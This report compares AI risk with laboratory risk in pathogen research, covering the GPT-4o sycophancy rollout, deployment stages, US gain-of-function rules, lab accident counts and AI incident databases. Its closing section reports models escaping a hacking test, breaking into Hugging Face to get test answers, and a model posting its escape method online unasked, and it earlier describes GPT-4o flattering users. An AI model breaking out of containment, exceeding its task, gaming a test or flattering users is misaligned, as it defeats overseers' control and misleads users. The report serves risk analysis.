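# Public Release as the Main Source of AI Risk, Compared with Laboratory Risk in Pathogen Research

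## What the comparison between AI and pathogen research claims

The comparison between artificial intelligence (AI) and research on dangerous pathogens concerns where harm begins, and therefore where governments should look for it. Governments oversee work on dangerous viruses and bacteria mainly at the laboratory, because an accident, a theft or a risky experiment there can start an outbreak. Some writers on AI policy want comparable rules for the companies that train AI models. Others reply that AI does most of its harm after a model's public release through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On that view, drug regulation and consumer-product law are better examples to follow.

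In spring 2004, two graduate students at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill with SARS, a severe and sometimes fatal lung disease. One student infected their mother, who died, and a nurse, through whom five more people caught it, according to CDC's *SARS Update* (2004). The World Health Organization concluded that the most likely cause was virus that staff had treated to make it harmless and then used in a general laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*. Officials traced the patients' contacts within hours of the alarm, and the outbreak stopped at nine reported cases.

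On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's tests had looked good and a small trial group had liked the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

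The SARS virus spread from one person to the next, and health officials had a chance to stop it at each step. The chatbot fault spread through a change OpenAI made to one model, which was live for everyone who used it within two days. The same central control let OpenAI undo the fault quickly. The evidence of harm also differs. One person died in the SARS outbreak, while OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but gave no count of people hurt.

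Laboratory accidents are a recurring problem. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of safety certification, cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff caused about 69 per cent. Some suspected cases remain unresolved. Young (2026) reports in *Russia's plague lab mystery* that Russian officials deny that an accident killed a worker at a plague institute in Irkutsk in autumn 2026, but have not disclosed the cause of death.

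### The stages of an AI model's life

A model starts with its developer, the company that trains it, and then passes to a widening circle of other people.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model from data and shapes its behaviour | The developer |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or alongside public release | The developer |
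| Staged release | Growing groups of outsiders get the model, with checks between the stages | The developer, which chooses the groups |
| Public release | Anyone can use the model through an app or a paid interface, or can download the weights | The developer, if the model runs on its computers; anyone with a copy, if the weights are public |
| Integration | An integrator (a business or person) builds the model into a product or service | The integrator designs the product; the developer can still change or cut off a model that it hosts |
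| Use as an agent | The model takes actions over many steps, using tools, accounts or other software | The user or integrator sets the task and grants the access; the developer keeps some control over a model that it hosts |

Developers have the most control during training over what a model will do. OpenAI takes a base model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The excessive flattery that users saw when OpenAI released its April 2025 update began in training, where the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked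 useful separately, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

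Google used a staged release for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. Its chief executive called Carbon the company's strongest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders had access at first. The first users in a staged release may still miss a fault. OpenAI gave the sycophantic GPT-4o a similar limited trial, and the participants rated it well.

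Public release puts AI models in front of very large numbers of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. These figures can't be added together or used to rank the companies, since one covers a week and the other a month, and some people use both products. They also don't show how many people use the strongest models. Since 9 October free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, and consumers must pay for the more recent Gemini 4 Argon, as Rijo notes. The figures do show roughly how many people a fault in a widely used model could reach. ChatGPT's weekly audience is now more than twice what it was when OpenAI shipped the sycophantic update.

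Many people use AI models through other products. Google's AI Mode, which builds its models into its search engine, had over 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Google is both developer and integrator in that case, but outside firms also integrate models on a large scale. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, according to company figures reported by CTV News, and OpenAI now lets outside software makers launch products within ChatGPT. Agents have fewer users so far. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product had over 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's total.

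The stages also repeat with each update, so "before release" and "after release" make sense only for a particular version of a model. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model, each with its own training, checks and rollout. In April 2025, GPT-4o had been public for almost a year, but the version that caused the trouble was days old.

### Three claims that often run together

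People who say that AI risk comes mainly from public release may mean that most harm from AI so far has happened after release. Or they may be predicting that most future harm, including catastrophes, will happen after release, or recommending that governments therefore concentrate their oversight on released models. The claim about past harm can be true even if the prediction and the recommendation are wrong.

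SARS shows how past cases can mislead a forecaster. Laboratory workers caught the virus in Singapore in September 2003 and in Taiwan that December. Both recovered and neither infected anyone else, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. Anyone forecasting from those two cases would have expected a laboratory infection not to spread. Four months after the Taiwan case, a laboratory infection in Beijing led to seven more cases outside the institute and a death.

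Two cases are a thin record. AI has a much longer one, but a long record of frequent, modest harms is still weak evidence about rare, enormous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that released models cause 1,000 units of harm every year, and that each year also carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident inside an AI company that would cause 1,000,000 units. The expected harm from the accident is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units a year, ten times the harm from released models. The chance of getting through ten years without the accident is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, and after such a decade every harm on record would have followed release. A tally of past incidents therefore cannot rule out such an accident, though this example does not show that one is likely.

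Records also overrepresent what outsiders can see. Millions of people can notice and report a fault in a public chatbot, but, as Maheshwari and colleagues observe, outsiders see little of how companies use their most capable models internally. Pathogen research has a similar problem. When Manheim and Lewis compiled *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, they found that no earlier list was complete, partly because the underlying case studies depended on people reporting their own accidents.

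The forecast may still be right. Audiences are growing, integrators are putting models into more products, and agents can take actions that older chatbots couldn't. A catastrophe could also follow release, for instance if a member of the public used a model to help build a weapon. But supporting the forecast requires reasons like these about how future harm would occur, because the record of past harm isn't enough on its own.

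The step to the recommendation has a different weakness, because the best place to prevent harm is often not the place where people get hurt. In Beijing, seven of the nine reported patients, including the one who died, caught SARS outside the laboratory, from a patient or a nurse. WHO nonetheless directed much of its advice at laboratories, telling them to check that their methods inactivate the virus and to handle treated material more carefully. Because doctors had been slow to spot the first cases, it also advised hospitals that health workers should ask patients with a contagious lung illness about their jobs and the health of people close to them.

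OpenAI's sycophancy fault similarly supports both oversight before release and oversight after it. Some of the company's expert testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, so OpenAI had a chance to stop the fault, but managers went ahead because the measurements looked good. A weekend of monitoring after release then confirmed the fault. In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, said that it would treat faults of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also concluded that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it to find problems.

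The recommendation follows from the forecast only if acting after release works at least as well as acting before it. That depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the release. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on computers the company controlled. No developer can do the same with weights that strangers have already downloaded. The recommendation could also be sound even if the forecast were wrong. A government that cannot inspect AI companies might sensibly start with the products it can see, even if it expected the worst harm to come from inside the companies.

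### Who has compared the two fields

David Manheim, who co-wrote the catalogue of pathogen exposures, has made the most direct comparison. "Biorisk" is the usual shorthand for danger from natural outbreaks, biological accidents and biological weapons. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), he compares the two fields under three headings and argues that the differences between biorisk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities.

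The first is what he calls the attack surface, everything a threat can damage. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine understands better every year. AI can do damage through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, courts and politics, few of which were built to withstand it. On mitigation, Manheim points to the large public health systems and the international ban on biological weapons, and finds nothing similar for AI. On standards, he notes that doctors and laboratories know what to report and to whom, while AI had no agreed reporting rules or body to receive reports.

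The last of these points is now dated. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted frameworks that call on frontier developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues describe. The point about attack surface has held up better, although one commenter objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their own field well understood. Manheim replied that biologists at least have accepted, though expensive, methods for finding out whether something works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. If he is right, that is a strong reason to monitor models after release. He added that even deployment is a poor test for later misuse.

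A more basic objection in the same discussion was that an analogy can be judged only for a particular argument, by whether the two things are alike in the respect that argument relies on. Manheim partly conceded, offering to retitle the post so that it called the analogy "often" unhelpful. He accepted narrow comparisons, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that governments must act early against anything that grows exponentially, but strongly opposed the blanket statement that AI needs regulating in the way that pathogens do. His three headings do not include timing, so the post leaves open whether the harm from AI starts before or after release.

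METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses the comparison for the opposite purpose. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says that society demands strong security in pathogen and nuclear research long before anyone deploys the technology, and asks the same of developers of powerful AI. METR grants that testing a model just before release, like a consumer product, would make sense if most AI risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. But it rejects that premise, which is very close to the forecast that most future harm will follow release.

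The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. METR compares AI to pathogen research in one respect, that merely holding or working with something dangerous can put outsiders at risk. By the commenter's test, the analogy is fair if powerful models really are dangerous to hold, and nothing under Manheim's three headings counts against it.

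## How pathogen oversight works inside the laboratory

Laboratory-centred oversight regulates what people do, hold and secure inside the laboratory. In the United States, separate sets of rules govern which experiments may go ahead, what containment they require and who may handle the most dangerous organisms. The rules on experiments are conditions of federal research funding, so an institution that takes none can largely ignore them. Restrictions on who may handle listed organisms are law and apply regardless of who funds the work.

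### One experiment under the July 2026 policy

The rules on experiments changed on 20 July 2026 with the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The seven outcomes are:

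- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules);
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist drugs or escape detection;
- making it hardier or helping it to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

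Suppose a university virologist wants to learn how a bird flu virus might adapt to mammals. Changing the species that a virus can infect is on the list, so the virologist must judge how likely the experiment is to cause such a change. If the experiment aims to cause one or runs a substantial risk of it, and serious harm to society could follow, no federal agency may fund it. If experts would see only a "non-trivial likelihood" of the change, the project counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review. Changes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count.

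Before applying for funding, the virologist decides that the project is in the "potential" category and attests to this in writing. The virologist also takes the project to the university's institutional review entity, which has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The virologist and the review entity write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

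The funding agency checks the paperwork and looks for dangerous work that the applicant has missed. If it is still considering the project, it asks the virologist and the review entity for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it no longer involves dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than offer a way to do that research safely. The virologist might propose to study one protein from the virus instead of the live virus. The plan also covers safeguards such as locked laboratories, cybersecurity and a warning to journal editors before anyone submits a paper.

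The file then goes to a single national committee, the independent third-party review body. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. Intelligence agencies may also give it information. The committee should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days for a public health or agricultural emergency or a matter critical to national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. The committee's independence is limited because the agencies that fund the research set it up and government officials sit on it, though it must confirm that members have no conflicts of interest.

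If the agency funds the work, the virologist must follow the plan, and the university's review entity checks at least once a year that they do. If the work looks like it may be dangerous gain-of-function research after all, the virologist must halt it immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report this can cost both the virologist and the university their current federal funding, and bar them from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The new funding terms also make it easier for the government to sue over a false certification, using the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

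Every later step depends on how the virologist, the person who most wants to run the experiment, first classifies the project. If they had attested that it carried no such risk, the national committee would probably never have seen it. The agency is supposed to catch mistakes, and the committee may audit up to 25 per cent of these negative statements each year.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy will be too strict or too loose. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could be either, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. Some evidence already suggests excessive caution. In 2025, agencies paused 40 projects under an earlier presidential order, and about half concerned tuberculosis,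 which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government fund better facilities and training than ban research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

It is also unclear how much of this system exists yet. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the national committee and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish their guidance (another passage allows 180 days). *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, says that NIH will keep the flagged projects on hold until both are in place. The NIH guidance was still outstanding in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes whose latest entry dates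 from 16 November, the day before the deadline. There has been no visible announcement of the committee either. On the public record, then, the virologist's proposal would currently reach the funding agency and wait there. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities.

### Barriers and cleared staff

How to contain the virus is a separate decision from whether to approve the experiment. For containment, US laboratories use four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

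| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Basic good practice, such as handwashing and no eating at the bench |
| 2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as salmonella | Limited access; ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
| 3 | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria and the SARS virus | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
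| 4 | Often fatal organisms with no good vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | A separate building or sealed zone; full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; a shower on the way out |

The bird flu project would normally need level 3 with some extra precautions. The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, so a laboratory may handle the same virus at one level to diagnose a patient and at a higher one to grow it in bulk. The AI company Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on this scheme.

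Containment can fail without anybody noticing, so laboratories also need rules on reporting. According to NIH's comparison of old and new rules (2026), the current guidelines require institutions to tell NIH immediately about a clear exposure at biosafety level 2, or even a possible one at level 3 or 4, and to report other significant accidents within 30 days. But the guidelines cover only research with genetically engineered or synthetic material, so they don't apply to an accident with an unmodified natural virus. In August 2026, NIH proposed to close this gap. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. The consultation closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the policy.

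The rules on people come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins. Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register, and everyone with access to it needs federal approval. The FBI checks each applicant against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars several groups, including fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes. Approval lasts for up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, the employer must also judge whether a person is trustworthy before granting access, and watch for warning signs afterwards. Highly pathogenic bird flu viruses are on the list, so our virologist and their whole team would need approval.

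Background checks can keep known criminals out of a laboratory, but they don't prevent mistakes by careful, honest technicians, which cause most of the accidents on record.

### What the accident record contains

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) counted 309 laboratory infections and eight deaths from them. They searched the medical literature and three collections of biosafety reports, in English, Chinese and German. Two of them searched separately and compared results, and a third checked the data. They found 164 reports, 94 of which had enough detail to use. They counted pathogen escapes from laboratories separately and found 16.

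Most of the infections involved less dangerous organisms. Salmonella Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused 154 of the 309, including 109 in a single outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones across 38 US states. About one infection in eight involved the more dangerous organisms in risk group 3, and three infections involved the most dangerous, in group 4. (Risk groups rank organisms, whereas biosafety levels rank precautions.) By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved group 3. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that the stricter rules for such organisms limit how many people are exposed to them. That would reduce infections among staff even if it did little to prevent escapes.

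Four of the 16 escapes stayed inside the building. Of the 12 that got out, three led to recorded human cases beyond the laboratory's staff: the Beijing SARS outbreak of 2004, a few polio cases in India, and a brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. In Lanzhou, a factory making brucella vaccine used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected. That is 34 times the 309 laboratory infections in the review, and more than 99 per cent of the human cases that the review attributes to escapes. Foot-and-mouth virus also escaped from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England in 2007 and contaminated nearby farms.

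*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent review, covers 250 reports of 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories had 276 of the infections, with eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, had 227, with five deaths. Needlestick injuries and poor use of protective equipment or containment were major risks in both settings. Clinical laboratories also often mishandled samples, while research laboratories often failed to decontaminate properly, a fault similar to the one that probably caused the Beijing outbreak.

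The two reviews share several authors and cover mostly the same years, so adding their totals would count many people twice. The count probably rose from 309 to 712 mainly because the second review used many more reports, not because it covered three extra years. The rise therefore doesn't mean that laboratories became more dangerous after 2021. Since a second search more than doubled the count, the true number could be much higher still.

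Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and published reports significantly understate the problem, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), a paper from the think tank Chatham House. The United States supplied 238 of the 309 infections in the earlier review and China 11, but much of that gap probably reflects differences in how often each country publishes its cases. If a laboratory worker catches something that is also spreading in the community, such as COVID-19, it may be impossible to tell where they caught it. On the other hand, Blacksell and colleagues suspect that their sources favour severe incidents, which would make the average accident look worse than it is.

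The count of eight deaths also covers only people infected in laboratories, not those they went on to infect. SARS is therefore not among the causes of those eight deaths, although the mother of the infected student in Beijing died of it. The size of the Beijing outbreak is also uncertain, since the review reports 11 cases and the official US account reports nine. Because the review starts in 2000, it omits the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, when anthrax from a Soviet military site killed at least 66 people.

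The infection counts in both reviews cannot show how likely an accident is in a typical laboratory, because nobody knows how many laboratories worldwide did this work over those years, or for how many hours.

### A formula for laboratory risk

That missing rate is one of four quantities anyone would need for an estimate of laboratory risk:

expected infections per year = laboratories × accidents per laboratory per year × chance that an accident spreads × people infected per outbreak

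As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 laboratories work on ordinary pathogens, each has one serious accident every ten years, 2 per cent of accidents start an outbreak, and an average outbreak infects 50 people. The expected toll is 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 50 = 10 infections a year. Now suppose five other laboratories have the same accident rate but work on an altered virus that spreads easily between people, so that 20 per cent of accidents start an outbreak and an average outbreak infects 100,000 people. Their expected toll is 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 10,000 infections a year, a thousand times that of the other 100 laboratories.

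If this is roughly right, it makes sense to single out a small class of experiments, as the July policy does, instead of treating every laboratory alike. Better training might at best halve the accident rate, and with it the expected toll, while stopping the five laboratories' work would remove almost all of it. The expected toll would also double if ten laboratories did this work instead of five, even if all of them were just as careful.

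The formula is much better for comparing measures than for predicting harm. Three of the 12 escapes that got outside the laboratory led to human cases in the community, but the true chance of spread is probably far below 25 per cent, because escapes that infect nobody are less likely to be reported in a journal. An average can also describe outbreaks badly. The Lanzhou outbreak was about a thousand times the size of any earlier human outbreak in the review, and engineered viruses have no outbreak record from which to calculate an average.

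Another limitation is that the formula counts only accidents. A thief or saboteur doesn't act at a steady rate per laboratory, and will try to make the pathogen spread.

### What the laboratory model takes for granted

The formula starts with the number of laboratories because the system assumes dangerous work happens in a limited number of places that officials can find. One national committee can review the riskiest proposals only if there are not too many of them. The system also assumes the people involved are known. The FBI can check everyone with access to a listed virus because their employers can supply their names.

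Oversight is also easier because a pathogen is a physical thing that staff can lock in a freezer, inventory and destroy. Pathogens are still hard to control because they can multiply and nobody can see them. In 2014 workers moving laboratories at NIH found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage, and US military laboratories have shipped live anthrax to other sites after failing to kill it. But shutting down a laboratory and destroying its stocks removes the hazard at that site.

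Laboratories do not intend to release dangerous pathogens to the public. They may send samples to other laboratories, but everyone considers any escape into the community a failure. Most AI developers, however, train models in order to release them to the public. A rule that treats every release to the public as an accident therefore has no direct equivalent for a commercial chatbot. It fits better with the theft of a model's weights, or with a model that its developer has decided not to release.

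The July policy already covers some risks beyond the physical pathogen. Its definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, so a mitigation plan may restrict what researchers tell journals. Researchers cannot take back a published recipe, just as AI developers cannot take back model weights that others have downloaded.

### Where pathogens already fall outside

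Privately funded research is the most obvious gap in oversight. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all its laboratories and report any that other funders pay for, but the policy only encourages the university to stop that work. A company that takes no federal money has no duties under the policy, though ignoring it could count against a later application for funding. The government accepts that a complete ban would need new legislation. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, describes three bills from early 2025 that would restrict only federal funding. One would ban certain federal grants, and the other two would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research.

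The policy also leaves out most research done entirely on computers. Scientists may develop and use software that designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Otherwise, the policy applies only when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House has promised a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. There is a reasonable case for exempting computer work, since a design cannot infect anyone and much of the same software helps to develop medicines. But safety then depends on the next barrier, which is the step from design to living organism.

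That step often involves ordering DNA by post. Many companies make DNA to order, and those that screen their orders can refuse a dangerous sequence or an unsuitable buyer. In June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked US lawmakers to make such screening compulsory. They feared that AI would make it easier for people who want biological weapons to get the knowledge they have lacked. The government has since adopted a new national screening policy, but NIH is applying it through grant conditions. According to Harvard Medical School's list, researchers with NIH grants must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the policy by 13 July 2027, and must do the same for machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench by 11 October 2027. Older screening requirements apply until then. A private buyer who wants to avoid the checks can look for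 a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

Cheaper tools also mean more people doing biology in more places. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a "grey zone" of hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials at the margins of the normal safety rules, usually without meaning harm. GovAI expects AI to enlarge this group, and suggests asking for proof of biosafety training or procedures before giving people access to the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities. In the formula, the number of laboratories rises and the accident rate probably does too, while the officials who would normally count laboratories and accidents lose track of them.

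Accidents also happen outside research laboratories. The Lanzhou outbreak came from a vaccine factory, as did three of the other escapes in the review by Blacksell and colleagues. Clinical laboratories accounted for nearly a third of the infections that Dhawan and colleagues found. Reviewing proposed experiments would not have prevented those accidents, though other safety rules cover factories and hospitals.

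Deliberate release is the hardest case for laboratory oversight. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. They bypassed research laboratories by buying the bacteria from a commercial supplier and growing them in their own laboratory. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a trusted anthrax researcher at a secure army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could bring charges. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

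GovAI notes that laboratory accidents are more common than deliberate attacks but usually do less damage. Laboratory rules should not be expected to deal with both. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard plan for US biological security, covers laboratory regulation and DNA screening together in one part of a chapter on prevention. Further chapters cover detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, responding to them and withstanding the damage. A country would need all of these measures even if its laboratories never had another accident.

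## What incident records show about when AI harm happens

Nobody counts accidents inside AI companies the way Blacksell and colleagues counted laboratory infections, so the evidence on when AI harm happens comes from catalogues of risks that experts have written about and databases of reported events. In both, most cases fall after deployment, when people other than the developer start using a system. The databases are the better test of the claim that most harm so far has followed release, because a catalogued risk may never have hurt anyone.

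### Risks that experts have described

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT maintain, is a catalogue of catalogues. The team looks for published frameworks that sort AI risks into types, copies out each risk, and labels it by cause and subject. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe the newest version, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Each risk gets one of three labels for timing:

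- "pre-deployment" if it occurs before anyone deploys the system, such as a weakness that a coding error leaves in a model;
- "post-deployment" if it occurs once the system is trained and in use, such as criminals misusing it;
- "other" if it spans both periods or the framework gives no clear time, such as the electricity that models consume.

The team could label 1,480 of the risks by cause, including timing. It labelled 62 per cent of these post-deployment, 13 per cent pre-deployment and 25 per cent other. An earlier version by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), with the same title, had 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks and the same percentages.

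*MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, breaks down the risks from the frameworks in that earlier version. Deliberate human acts after deployment made up 18 per cent of the risks, and unintended behaviour by deployed AI systems made up 15 per cent. The largest group before deployment was human error, at 4 per cent.

These percentages are shares of mentions. If ten frameworks each list online fraud, the repository gains ten entries, while an engineered pandemic listed in one framework adds only one. Slattery and colleagues did not try to capture how likely or severe each risk is. They also say that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats from development, which is a reason to distrust the split as a guide to priorities. The 62 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of what people who write about AI risk tend to discuss, but very weak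 evidence of where harm occurs.

### Events that people have reported

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which records harms and near harms. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that collects news from around the world and groups articles about the same event. It labels the event an incident if AI caused harm, or a hazard if AI plausibly could.

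Both collections are growing. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD monitor had recently averaged more than 300 a month, and at the start of 2026 its software logged 435 in a single month, more than the database's editors recorded in all of 2025. Most of that gap must come from how the two collections gather incidents, since the same world events are available to both.

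The number of recorded incidents kept growing during 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November to January. Entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November, which implies about 210 more entries since the end of July, or 60 a month. The OECD monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September. That total includes entries in which AI harmed no person or organisation, such as one from that week about a speech in which China's minister of state security warned about AI.

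These increases do not measure how dangerous AI is becoming. ChatGPT's weekly audience more than doubled between April 2025 and September 2026, so incidents could multiply even if the risk to each user stayed the same. Journalists also write far more about AI than before. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) therefore analyses shares of coverage across 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and presents the results as trends in what the media report.

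The AI Incident Database also publishes timing labels for 988 of its entries, using the MIT categories. It lists 958 (97 per cent) as post-deployment, 22 (about 2 per cent) as pre-deployment and 8 as other, a much more lopsided split than in the catalogue of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs a tracker based on the same database, found that pre-deployment events did not exceed a few per cent in any year.

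A language model assigned the labels. To check this approach, the MIT team had two people classify ten incidents and compared eight models' labels with their agreed answers (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The models did best on the labels for cause, which include timing, and all of them matched the agreed answers more closely than the two people matched each other. These results are reassuring for ordinary cases, but if only one incident in 50 is pre-deployment, a set of ten will usually contain none, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model would recognise one.

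### The 148 entries from May to July 2026

The timing labels cover only part of the database, and its newest entries include several events from inside AI companies. Atherton, who edits the database, sorts the 148 entries for May to July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | Entries | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice of a woman's daughter in a fake kidnapping call |
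| Political influence | 25 | Fake videos of politicians before an election in Kosovo |
| False legal and other formal records | 19 | Invented citations in court filings |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road and was swept away |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | Fake nude pictures of classmates |
| Privacy, identity and other fake media | 12 | An image that misled officials searching for an escaped wolf |
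| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | ChatGPT's alleged help in planning a mass shooting |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | A support chatbot that let attackers take over Instagram accounts |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Software that allegedly helped landlords to set rents |

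Many of these entries are allegations. Their titles often include words like "reportedly" and "purportedly" because the database indexes what people have reported, and a listing does not mean the report is true.

An entry counts as a pre-release case if the event began inside the company that developed the AI system and at least one system involved was not yet public. Two of the 148 entries (1.4 per cent) qualify, both in the group for agents and cybersecurity.

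The first is an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills in July 2026. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained solutions to the test. One of the models was unreleased (Fortune, 2026). The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, so a rule that required every model involved to be unreleased would exclude this case. The second is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026). Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed test environment and contact a researcher. The model did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The entry covers only the posting.

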